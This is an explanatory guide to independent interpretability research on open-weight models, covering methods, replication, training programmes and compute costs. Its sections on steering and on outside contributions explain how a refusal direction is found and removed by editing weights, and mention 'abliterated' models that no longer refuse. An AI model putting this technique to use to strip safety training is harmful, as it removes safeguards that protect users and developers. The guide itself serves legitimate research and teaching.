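# Independent and small-lab interpretability research on open-weight models: resources, replication and credibility

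## What open weights let an outsider see and change

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model as it turns input text into output text. Large AI companies study their own systems, while students, unaffiliated researchers and small laboratories work mostly on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These outside researchers often post their findings on blogs and forums before peer review. How much to trust such a finding depends partly on what the researcher had access to.

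### From a sentence to a prediction

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them, and they stay fixed once training ends. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Nothing in the weights file marks which numbers hold grammar and which hold geography.

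A researcher can run the model and observe its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Unlike the weights, the activations change with each input.

Suppose the input is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each: a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for that token. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the residual stream and adds to it. Leaving some rescaling aside, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for one layer like this:

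vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. At the final "of", it can bring in what earlier layers computed about "Eiffel Tower" a few tokens back. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Models often seem to retrieve facts in their MLPs, so the link from the tower to Paris may well come from one of them. Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that earlier components have written, and a researcher can separate that sum into its terms. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens the residual stream to a shared memory for this reason.

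After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token from those (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). In this example, that token would probably be "Paris". The software then adds the new token to the input and runs the computation again.

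Neurons are units inside the MLP. The MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights to get a much longer list of numbers, puts each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result back down to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is one neuron, with one activation per token. Barez and colleagues describe an idealised case in which a neuron has a large positive activation whenever the token is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes it. Many neurons respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a human reader, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In some designs, including the gated MLPs of Meta's Llama 3, an activation can also be negative. A neuron's positive and negative activations can correspond to different things, so it can make sense to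 count each sign, or neuron pole, separately.

Larger parts such as attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, are also polysemantic, and Sharkey and colleagues judge whole layers too coarse to be natural parts. Much current work therefore looks for directions, which are patterns across many numbers such that moving the residual stream along the pattern changes one thing about the output.

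### What each kind of access permits

How much of this an outsider sees depends on what the developer hands over. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, borrow their grades of access from software testing: black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (some internal information) and white-box (everything inside the model). They add "outside-the-box" access for material about how the developer made it. In practice an outsider meets roughly these situations:

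| Access | What the researcher gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Text | Tests of behaviour |
| Programming interface that returns probabilities | Text, plus the likeliest next tokens and their probabilities | Finer tests of behaviour; some measure of confidence |
| Downloaded weights | Every weight, activation and gradient (how the output would shift if a given number changed) | Reading and altering the internals; further training |
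| Weights with training data, code and checkpoints | All of that and the model's history | Tracing a behaviour back to its training |

A model's text output is enough for some purposes. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept a closed model as evidence that some system can do a given task, and as a source of answers that a person can check independently, such as a mathematical proof. Explaining a closed model's behaviour is harder, because an outsider cannot tell which part of a chat product produced an answer. The product surrounds the language model with a system prompt, filters and perhaps a web search, mostly undocumented. It also changes under the same name. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, their scores on a prime-number recognition test shifted by as much as 60% within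 three months.

A model's probabilities for possible next words can reveal much that its most probable word does not. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something. To test whether the model's predictions fit the physical world, a researcher would compare the probability of "leaves", which is odd but would work, with that of "water", which would not. Asking the model to state its probabilities is no substitute for reading them directly, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computed.

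Few services return these probabilities, and those that do cover only a few tokens. Chauvin and colleagues tested the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and 23% gave probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens at each step, so "leaves" may not be among them. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini returned probabilities, but the other closed endpoints tested refused the request or returned nothing usable. Newer models may be more restrictive still, though the evidence here is users' complaints, not company statements. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support the feature. A user on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports getting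 nothing from Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had worked.

Downloading the weights removes all these limits for anyone who has a computer with enough memory to run the model. The researcher can read the full probability distribution and every activation, overwrite any of them during a computation, edit the weights or train the model further. The copy also stays the same, whatever the developer releases next. As an intermediate option, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States hosts widely used open-weight models and lets researchers read their internal states remotely.

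### Open weights and fully open models

The weights do not show how a model was trained. Most models called open source are only open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because their developers publish the weights but not the training code and data. Meta's Llama models are an example.

Definitions of full openness are disputed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, accepts training data that a developer documents but cannot share, while stricter European proposals require that every token be redistributable. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model that falls between these standards. Outsiders could rebuild about 99% of its training mixture, but one commercially licensed corpus is unavailable to them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a more open release, in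 which the developers published the training datasets, the code and the major checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

Whether open weights are enough depends on the question. With the weights alone, a researcher can find, measure and remove a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Identifying the training documents that produced the direction also requires the training data, and checking whether it existed before the developer began teaching the model to behave as an assistant requires earlier checkpoints.

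Undisclosed training data also causes problems for researchers who aren't studying training. *Instella* (2025), which describes another fully open model, notes that undisclosed data makes it hard to check for contamination, the presence of test questions in the training set. An outsider might spend a month studying how a model works out an answer that it had actually memorised. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as model families with enough published information to avoid this problem, and add that several training runs from different random starting points would support stronger conclusions than one.

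### Reading and changing activations

Researchers can read a model's activations with probes and sparse autoencoders, and change them with ablation, patching and steering. They have to change something inside the model to test whether it causes the output.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To test whether the model represents grammatical number, the researcher could run two thousand sentences through it, save the residual-stream vector at each subject noun in layer 10, label each noun singular or plural, and fit the classifier on half of them. If the classifier sorts the other half far better than chance, layer 10 carries information about number. This does not show that the model uses that information, because simple probes like this generally give no causal evidence, according to Barez and colleagues.

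A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, and training teaches it to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a very large learned set:

activation ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

For any one token, an SAE gives nearly all of its directions a strength of zero. The usual reason for using one is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so concepts share neurons and have to be separated. Given the vector at "bank" in "she paid the cheque in at the bank", a good SAE might return one direction that is otherwise active on financial institutions and another that is active on buildings. A person or another model names each direction after reading the passages where it is strongest. The names can be wrong, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the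 directions may be illusory or have no causal role. They also treat superposition as unproven in large language models.

Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average, so the researcher can see how the model's behavior changes. In patching, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it, the researcher stores the activations from one pass through the model and substitutes some of them into a later pass. One could store them for the Eiffel Tower sentence, then run the same sentence about the Colosseum and replace a single MLP's output at the monument's name with the stored one. If the probability of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, that MLP carries at least part of the fact. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis can find a real causal path and miss others that do the same job, and when a researcher removes one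 component, others can make up for the loss (the "hydra effect").

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

Refusal is a well-known case. A researcher averages the model's activations over requests it refuses and over requests it answers, then subtracts the second average from the first. Adding the resulting direction to the residual stream makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction with these effects may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

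### Reproduction, replication and the generalisation test

Suppose a small lab reports that subtracting one direction at layer 14 of Model A cuts refusals from 95% of harmful requests to 10%. If somebody else tries it and refusals stay at 95%, the meaning of that null result depends on what they did.

A reproduction re-runs the lab's own code and data on Model A, so a failure is very weak evidence about refusal. Either the published files are not the ones that produced the lab's number, or the set-up differs somewhere. Michaelov and colleagues count quantisation (storing the weights in fewer bits), hardware and software versions as substantial sources of irreproducibility, and a student running a compressed copy on a rented machine may differ from the lab on all three.

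In a replication, they wrote new code from the lab's description, still using Model A, and the claim itself is now in some doubt. The effect may have depended on a choice the lab never wrote down, such as the token position at which it took the averages, or either program may have a bug. If the lab's own code still gives 10%, the next step is to compare the two programs line by line to find the difference.

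Repeating an experiment from Model A on Model B tests whether the finding generalises. A null result on Model B leaves the claim about Model A unchanged, because Model B may represent refusal in another layer or through several directions at once, and an intervention that steers one model may not transfer to the next. The null result does count against the broader claim, if anyone made it, that language models in general have a single refusal direction.

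When a claim concerns the internals of a closed model, an outsider can only test whether it generalises. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose developer provides internal states, so nobody outside the company can re-run or rebuild an experiment that depends on them. Even purely behavioural work can become impossible to repeat. Nobody can repeat the prime-number comparison, for example, because the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 it used are no longer available.

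Outsiders can inspect and change the weights of open models, but the strongest models appear to be closed. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese developer Moonshot says that Kimi K3, its most powerful open-weight model, still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, even though the company has an incentive to claim otherwise. Moonshot also reports that Kimi K3 beats some closed models on particular tasks.

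When a large company announces that it has found something inside its best model, an independent researcher can look for the same thing in Kimi, Llama or another model that anyone can download. Finding it makes the original claim more plausible, but a failure to find it could mean that the company was wrong, that the effect needs a larger model or a different training history, or that the researcher looked in the wrong layer. Work on open models can rule out only the last explanation with any confidence. Results from open models would be better evidence about the company's model if separately trained models reliably developed similar internals. Barez and colleagues list that idea among the field's core hypotheses, none of which has been rigorously proved.

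## Who does this work, how they enter it and what they have contributed

Anyone can download open-weight models such as Kimi or Llama and study their internals. Some of the people who do this are hobbyists with unrelated jobs. Others are undergraduates, or doctoral students whose research groups work on something else. Many go through mentored programmes that last a few months, and some then join or found small labs, such as Transluce, a non-profit, or Goodfire, a start-up that had raised $50 million by September 2025.

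Nobody has a good count of independent and small-lab interpretability researchers. Most of those who post on forums call the study of model internals "mechanistic interpretability". *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports 100 papers on the subject across three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before. That figure leaves out forum posts. It may also miss papers by academics, since many researchers on related topics may not know the term, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

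### Mentored programmes and small grants

MATS is the largest of the full-time programmes described here. It is a non-profit that pairs fellows with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller organisations. It grew from 31 fellows and 7 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*) to 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*), and in 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. Only some of the fellows study model internals, because the seven tracks include policy and biosecurity.

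LASR Labs, in London, puts people in teams of three or four, and each team has to finish a paper. It says past participants have ranged from undergraduates to engineers with a decade at Google. Pivotal Research also runs a London fellowship, advertised for early 2026 in its *AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow*. SPAR is easier to combine with a degree or a job because it is remote and part-time. Many of its participants arrive with no research experience, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*.

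| Programme | Time and place | Support |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, full-time, Berkeley or London | $6,400 a month, compute, housing, meals and travel |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 13 weeks, full-time, London | £15,000, food, office space and flights |
| Pivotal Research, early 2026 | 9 weeks, full-time, London | £6,000–£8,000, meals, and help with travel, housing and compute |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months, remote, 5–20 hours a week | A mentor and a research team |

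MATS gives two figures for compute. Its winter 2027 announcement offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month, while its website lists $24,000 for the whole programme, or $8,000 a month. Applicants whose projects depend on the higher figure may want to check with MATS first.

Admission to mentorship programs is competitive. Applicants to the empirical track at MATS may face a reasoning test, a coding assessment of three to five hours, and interviews or work tests set by individual mentors. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, but the most popular project of the previous autumn drew 249 applications, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*.

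People who want to work alone can apply for a grant. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offers up to $20,000 and usually decides within about five days. Its *Rapid Grants* reports $4.3 million awarded across 1,362 grants, or roughly $3,200 each. The first 77 grants were much smaller. According to *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, they averaged about $650 and mostly paid for computing time and model access for people running evaluations, training small models or repeating safety research. For people leaving a job, BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists career-transition awards of $20,000 to $200,000, with $5.3 million given to 84 people or projects so far. These totals include work on biological risks.

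BlueDot Impact favours applicants who are already part of its courses or the safety community, and it can't send funds to some countries, including China, India, Iran and Russia.

Most of this support comes from people worried about catastrophic risk from AI, and they choose projects accordingly. Open Philanthropy granted LASR Labs £230,010 from a budget for reducing global catastrophic risks (*LASR Labs Fellowship Program*), and LASR Labs requires every project to address a concrete threat of that kind. Students with unrelated questions, such as how a model represents Finnish grammar, will probably need to find other support.

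The programmes report good outcomes. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security, and LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, credits MATS with Apollo's existence. But both percentages are self-reported, and they don't show how many of these alumni, who were selected from many applicants, would have found such work anyway.

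### Nanda's path for beginners

Applicants with some research to show have a better chance. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has published detailed advice on how to do research before anyone has trained you. He has supervised about 60 MATS fellows and has no doctorate himself. He last updated the main body of the advice in September 2025.

He allows at most a month, or about 200 working hours, for the basics. In that time the beginner writes a small transformer from scratch and works through selected chapters of ARENA, a set of coding tutorials. The beginner also learns to use patching, probes and ready-made sparse autoencoders, and to read the passages that activate a component most strongly.

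One of Nanda's exercises combines several of these skills. The beginner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through GPT-2 Small, and subtracts the average activation on the sad prompts from the average on the happy ones. They then add the resulting vector to the residual stream while GPT-2 writes, and ask another model to rate how happy the text is. The results depend a lot on the strength of the vector, so Nanda tells people to try several values.

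After that month, the beginner spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. Repeating and slightly extending a published paper is a good choice. The beginner then moves to sprints of one or two weeks and decides at the end of each whether to continue. Nanda advises dropping the project by default and starting another, unless it is going very well.

He chose this order mainly because people discover some kinds of mistake sooner than others. A bug in an experiment may show up within the hour, but it can take weeks to learn that the experiment was a poor choice and months to learn that the whole idea was. He therefore has people practise coding and running experiments first, and borrow ideas from existing papers until they have better judgement. He also thinks that academics in particular spend too long reading, since someone in the middle of a project knows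 what they need to look up.

Nanda also wants beginners to assume that a result is false until they have tried hard to disprove it, and to be more suspicious of exciting results, because most true results are dull. His example is RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its developers first attributed its success to a meaningful steering vector, but later work found that the vector worked because it was large enough to disrupt the model, and that a random one did just as well. A beginner who steers a model should therefore compare the result with the effects of a random vector and of changing the prompt.

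Nanda warns that he is biased, that many of the links in his advice lead to his own work, and that there is no single correct way to learn research. The path he describes prepares people for independent work and perhaps for an academic lab, but large companies expect much stronger engineering. It also can't replace a good mentor, which he considers a major advantage. Even with his experience, he suspects that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false.

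Nanda reports that fellows new to the field often publish at a top conference within a few months, but those fellows passed a demanding selection and then had weekly supervision. Their success is weak evidence of how a student working alone would do with the same timetable. The timetable still seems sensible for that student, mainly because a failed project takes only a few days.

### Four contributions from outside the large companies

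In August 2020 a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist posted the logit lens on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The method computes next-token scores after every layer of a model instead of only after the last one. Nostalgebraist applied it to GPT-2, OpenAI's open-weight model of 2019, and found that the middle layers often gave sensible guesses, which later layers refined. With the Eiffel Tower sentence, a researcher might see "Paris" become the top guess well before the last layer.

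The method takes a few lines of code and no training. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe it as widely used in mechanistic work but note that critics consider its causal explanations largely incomplete. It also gives poor readings on some models, which Nora Belrose and colleagues addressed in 2023 with the tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer.

TransformerLens is a software library that made other people's experiments easier. Nanda wrote it in 2022, after he left Anthropic and found the public tools for independent research frustrating. It loads an open-weight model and lets the user save or overwrite almost any activation with a short function. ARENA's tutorials use it, so many beginners learn the subject through it. In September 2025 Nanda still recommended it for models of up to about 9 billion parameters, and suggested another library, nnsight,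 for larger ones. The early versions worked best with small models, which probably helps explain why so much beginners' work is about small models.

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, a London start-up, posted early results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and three others released a preprint, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They had trained SAEs on two small open-weight models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. On an automated measure of interpretability, the directions the SAEs found scored higher than single neurons or directions from older statistical techniques.

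Anthropic published similar work on a one-layer model a few weeks later, so the outsiders can't claim sole credit for what followed. In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4. Enthusiasm for SAEs has since declined. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the method relies on the assumption that a model represents concepts linearly and sparsely, and that testing whether the directions it finds have any causal effect takes substantial resources. By September 2025 Nanda was describing work on small improvements to SAEs, including some of his own papers, as a fad near its end. He still recommends SAEs for exploring a behaviour when the researcher doesn't know what to look for.

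The refusal direction, the previous section's example of steering, came out of a MATS project. Andy Arditi and colleagues, supervised by Nanda, posted the work on LessWrong in April 2024 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They found a refusal direction in all 13 open-weight chat models they tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters, and could remove it permanently by editing the weights.

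Hobbyists soon used this to release "abliterated" models, copies of open-weight models that no longer refuse. The result showed safety researchers how little effort it takes to undo a developer's safety training once the weights are public. In 2025 Tom Wollschläger and colleagues reported several independent directions that control refusal, which weakens the claim that there is only one. Nanda now suggests the original experiment as a first replication, because a beginner can reuse the same prompts on a new model.

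Some of this work is only loosely independent of the large companies. A former Anthropic employee wrote TransformerLens, and a Google DeepMind employee supervised the refusal project. Nostalgebraist's post comes closest to the popular picture of an amateur working alone.

### Two communities that study the same models

All four contributions spread partly through blogs and forums. Academics who studied language had been studying the internals of language models for years before any of them appeared. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace this academic community to about 2016, when its members were analysing the recurrent networks that came before transformers. The community held its first dedicated workshop, BlackBoxNLP, in 2018, and by 2020 ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, had an interpretability track.

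The newer community began with a series of articles on vision models that started in 2020. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the series. He wanted to separate his work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a model's answer and which many researchers had begun to distrust. He and several colleagues then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. AI safety researchers formed a movement around the term and began studying language models without engaging with the researchers who were already studying them.

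As a result, Saphra and Wiegreffe argue, newer researchers often reinvent the older community's methods and rediscover its findings. Steering vectors descend from word arithmetic, which became popular in 2013 when researchers discovered that they could add and subtract word vectors. Arguments about what a single neuron means are also old.

Probes are the most useful case for a beginner to study. Early studies trained probes on language models and reported what grammatical information the models encoded. Other researchers then found that many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, so the original scores were very weak evidence of what the models had learned. Researchers responded with control tests and stricter designs. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that SAEs have many of the same weaknesses.

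A newcomer may never hear about that episode, because popular guides often start their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite one of Nanda's reading lists as an example. Nanda's advice to start experiments early and skim most papers makes newcomers more likely to miss it. He does call accidentally repeating old work a common mistake, and he tells people to search the literature with a language model before they start. But the search works less well for people who can't describe what they are looking for because they don't know that "probing" once had a crisis.

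Saphra and Wiegreffe, who work at Harvard and the non-profit research institute Ai2, sympathize with the older community, but they credit the newer one with including causal tests more often in its studies of attention. They also say its discovery of induction heads went beyond earlier work on single attention heads. Induction heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", they find what followed earlier copies of "A" and predict "B".

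The division between the two groups has become less clear since 2024. *Position* (2026) identified 108 papers on interpretability or explainability among 1,978 accepted at ACL, and 79 among 2,871 at the vision conference CVPR. ACL also had the larger share of mechanistic papers, even though the term came from vision. Saphra and Wiegreffe had already noticed that money and attention gave academics a reason to adopt the newer "mechanistic" label. Relabelling would raise the count of mechanistic papers without changing what people cite, so these figures don't show that the two groups now read each other's work.

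### Useful scrutiny or small studies on old models

One view is that outside researchers check things that companies have little reason to check. Arditi and colleagues compared 13 models from several developers, whereas a company would naturally start with its own. Project titles in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) include a test of activation probes on Indonesian and a reproduction of a study by FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, on whether models will try to persuade people about harmful topics. Neither project is likely to bring much recognition, but such checks are needed because a probe tested only in English, for example, may fail in other languages. A group called Second Look Research concentrates on replications and publishes them openly, according to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026).

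The less flattering view is that outsiders mostly repeat small experiments on models that no longer matter. Much of the evidence for this comes from Nanda. He finds that people who have followed the field from a distance are often well out of date, and that many continue lines of work whose main lesson is already known. For example, he once studied tiny networks trained on arithmetic but no longer recommends it. His own steering exercise uses GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019.

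Outsiders also have fewer people to catch their mistakes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* contrasts leading experts, whose studies go through rigorous internal checks, with a wider community that has no such assurance. But it opens with two credible-looking, peer-reviewed papers that proposed competing explanations of one mechanism in a neural network. Established researchers may not always be much stricter than amateurs, so a missing control is weak evidence that an amateur wrote the paper. *Position* found that, across six recent editions of the main machine-learning conferences, on average only 56% of the interpretability papers surveyed claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model.

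The successes above don't show how much this work typically contributes, because they are well known for having succeeded and nobody has counted the posts that led nowhere. Publication totals don't help much either. MATS reports 215 papers and 17,000 citations, an average of about 79 citations per paper, but a few well-known papers could account for most of them.

Both views are probably right about different work. A small, old model is good enough for developing a method, as Pythia-70M was for sparse autoencoders, and for checking a claim about that same model. It provides poor evidence about how a current model with a thousand times as many parameters works. The critics' complaint is strongest when someone generalizes from GPT-2 to "language models" in a post. Often the author knows this and used GPT-2 because it runs on a laptop, while a recent large model needs rented hardware.

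## Choosing a model and paying for the compute

The research question mostly determines how large a model a study needs, and model size determines most of the cost. It makes sense to settle the question first, then find the smallest model that shows the behaviour being studied, before choosing a numerical precision, a graphics card (GPU) and software.

### The smallest model that shows the behaviour

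GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters and can continue a repeated pattern or make a verb agree with its subject, so a laptop is enough to study how it does either. It is no use for studying refusal, because OpenAI never trained it to act as an assistant. Studying refusal takes a chat model, perhaps one with only a billion or two parameters. Questions about long chains of reasoning, or about whether a model notices that someone is testing it, probably need far larger models, and it is hard to know in advance how large. The introspection study discussed later got a null result even with a 405-billion-parameter model.

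A researcher can find the right model size cheaply by testing behaviour before analysing internals. For example, Meta released Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and a researcher could run fifty prompts on all three through a hosted service. At 1,000 tokens per prompt and $1 per million tokens, that costs five cents a model. If the smallest model shows the behaviour on 45 prompts and rarely on control prompts, the researcher can study it first and use the larger ones at the end to test whether the findings generalise. If it shows the behaviour on only six, an analysis of its internals would mostly pick up noise.

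### Memory and precision

A GPU works fastest when its own memory holds the whole model. The rule for estimating how much memory that takes is:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + room for activations

Developers commonly release weights at 2 bytes (16 bits) per parameter. At that precision, a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB and fits on one 80 GB card, with 16 GB to spare. A model with 405 billion parameters takes 810 GB. Rented servers, or nodes, usually have eight cards, which hold 640 GB in total if each has 80 GB, so the model doesn't fit. At 1 byte per parameter it takes 405 GB and fits, with 235 GB to spare. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, but the memory has to hold all of them, so their memory needs depend on the total parameter count.

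The memory needed for activations depends on how many the researcher saves. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, one token's vector takes about 10 kilobytes per layer, or 655 kilobytes for all 64 layers. Saving every layer would fill the spare 16 GB after about 24,000 tokens, and sooner in practice, because the model's cache of earlier tokens uses the same memory. Most studies need only a few layers and positions, and a program can move those activations to ordinary memory after each batch.

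Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. The usual method stores gradients and running averages alongside the weights, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter. Updating every parameter of a 32-billion-parameter model therefore takes roughly 512 GB, not counting activations.

Quantisation is the obvious way to save money. At 1 byte per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter model needs 32 GB and runs on a 48 GB card. But rounding the weights shifts every activation a little. A large steering effect will probably still show up, but the rounding may hide a small difference between two probabilities, and a probe trained on the quantised model may work less well on the original. A reasonable compromise is to explore with the quantised model and repeat the main result at 2 bytes per parameter.

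Disk space follows similar arithmetic. Suppose someone saves one layer's activations for 100 million tokens, to train an SAE on a model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, as Gemma 2 2B's does:

100,000,000 × 2,304 × 2 bytes ≈ 461 GB

Saving all 26 layers of that model would take about 12 terabytes. The probe described earlier for singular and plural nouns needs one vector from each of two thousand sentences, or 9 megabytes in total.

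### What a card costs in late 2026

These are hourly prices for renting a single GPU, from Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* (November 2026) and Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* (October 2026). Lambda adds tax to its prices. The third column leaves a fifth of the memory free for activations.

| Card | Memory | Largest model at 2 bytes | Runpod | Lambda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 9.6 billion | $0.89 | – |
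| RTX A6000 | 48 GB | 19 billion | $0.69 | $1.09 |
| A100 PCIe | 80 GB | 32 billion | $2.09 | – |
| H100 SXM | 80 GB | 32 billion | $4.39 | $4.29 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 56 billion | $5.29 | – |
| B300 | 288 GB | 115 billion | $8.99 | – |

Older GPUs are often a better choice for this work than the newest ones. An A100 can hold the same model as an H100 at half the price, and an A6000 has twice the memory of a 4090 and costs less. The older cards are slower, but that may not matter to a researcher who spends most of their time reading output.

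For very large models, the newest cards can be the better deal. At Runpod's rates, four B300s cost $35.96 an hour and have 1,152 GB of memory between them, enough for the 405-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter. Eight H100s cost $35.12 an hour but can hold the model only at 1 byte. Two B300s can also hold it at 1 byte, for $17.98 an hour, so quantising the model halves the hourly cost on B300s.

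A budget drawn up in the summer may already be too low. *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026), from Vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out their machines, listed Runpod's H100 SXM at $2.99 an hour on 20 July. By November it cost 47% more, although Lambda charged the same $3.99 per card for an eight-card H100 node in July and October. Hourly prices move in jumps because providers fix a price and change it only when too many or too few of their cards are in use, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis also found that hourly rentals were sold out across all types of GPU early in the year, so it is worth having accounts with two providers.

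Researchers can also rent GPUs for less than the list price. In mid-October the median advertised H100 rate was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Runpod's Community Cloud starts at $1.19 for an A100 PCIe. On Vast.ai the median H100 price was $2.40 in November, and interruptible machines, which the owner can take back at any moment, cost 30–50% less, according to Thunder Compute's *Vast.ai GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). Thunder Compute competes with Vast.ai, so it has no obvious reason to understate those prices. Interruptible machines suit jobs that save their progress often, such as running a long list of prompts.

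Google's Colab, which runs Python notebooks in a browser, may be the cheapest option. *Colab GPUs Features & Pricing* (2024), whose paid rates were rechecked in March 2026, lists an 80 GB A100 at $0.75 an hour and a 96 GB card at $0.87. Ten dollars bought 13 hours on that A100, or 84 hours on a T4, a much older card. These rates predate the autumn price rises. Hivenet, which sells computing itself, checked Google's documentation in August 2026 and points out in *google colaboratory gpu complete guide to free cloud gpu access and limitations* that paying doesn't guarantee a particular card or uninterrupted use.

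### Three budgets

The three projects below differ mainly in model size. The first could be Nanda's steering exercise, or a set of probes on Gemma 2 2B. The second studies Qwen3-32B at full precision, and the third runs Llama 3.1 405B at 1 byte per parameter on the common eight-card node. Using two B300s instead, if available, would cut the third project's rental cost by about half.

| | Free Colab or a laptop | One A100 for a week | Eight H100s for a day |
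|---|---|---|---|
| Rental at Runpod's prices | $0 | $351 | $843 |
| Reserve for failed runs | $10 | $176 | $421 |
| 500 GB of storage for a month | $0 | $35 | $35 |
| Judge model | $5 | $50 | $50 |
| Total | $15 | $612 | $1,349 |

The reserve is a guess, set at half the rental, with $10 of paid Colab time for the free project. A run can fail because the program runs out of memory at hour six, or because it read the wrong layer and nobody noticed until afterwards. These mistakes cost less on a small model of the same family. Llama 3.1 8B fits on an RTX 4090, where an hour of debugging costs $0.89, compared with $35.12 on the eight-card node. Downloading the 405 GB of weights to that node at 200 megabytes a second takes 34 minutes, or about $20 of rental.

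A judge is a second model that rates the first model's output, for example on how happy it sounds. Testing 10 layers at 20 steering strengths on 50 prompts produces 10,000 answers. If each rating takes 1,000 input tokens, including the judge's instructions, the total is 10 million tokens. The table assumes $5 per million, about what SemiAnalysis pays on average for its own use of AI tools. Runpod charges $1 per million for IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small and $10 for a quantised Qwen3 32B. Running an open-weight judge on the GPU already in use avoids the fee.

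The figure for a week of A100 time is for a card running day and night. Forty working hours would cost only $84 if the researcher shuts the machine down each evening. Runpod still charges for storage while the machine is off, and it doubles the price of the machine's own disk to $0.20 per GB a month. At that rate, the 461 GB of saved activations would cost $92 a month, compared with $32 on Runpod's standard network storage.

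### Ways to avoid the rental

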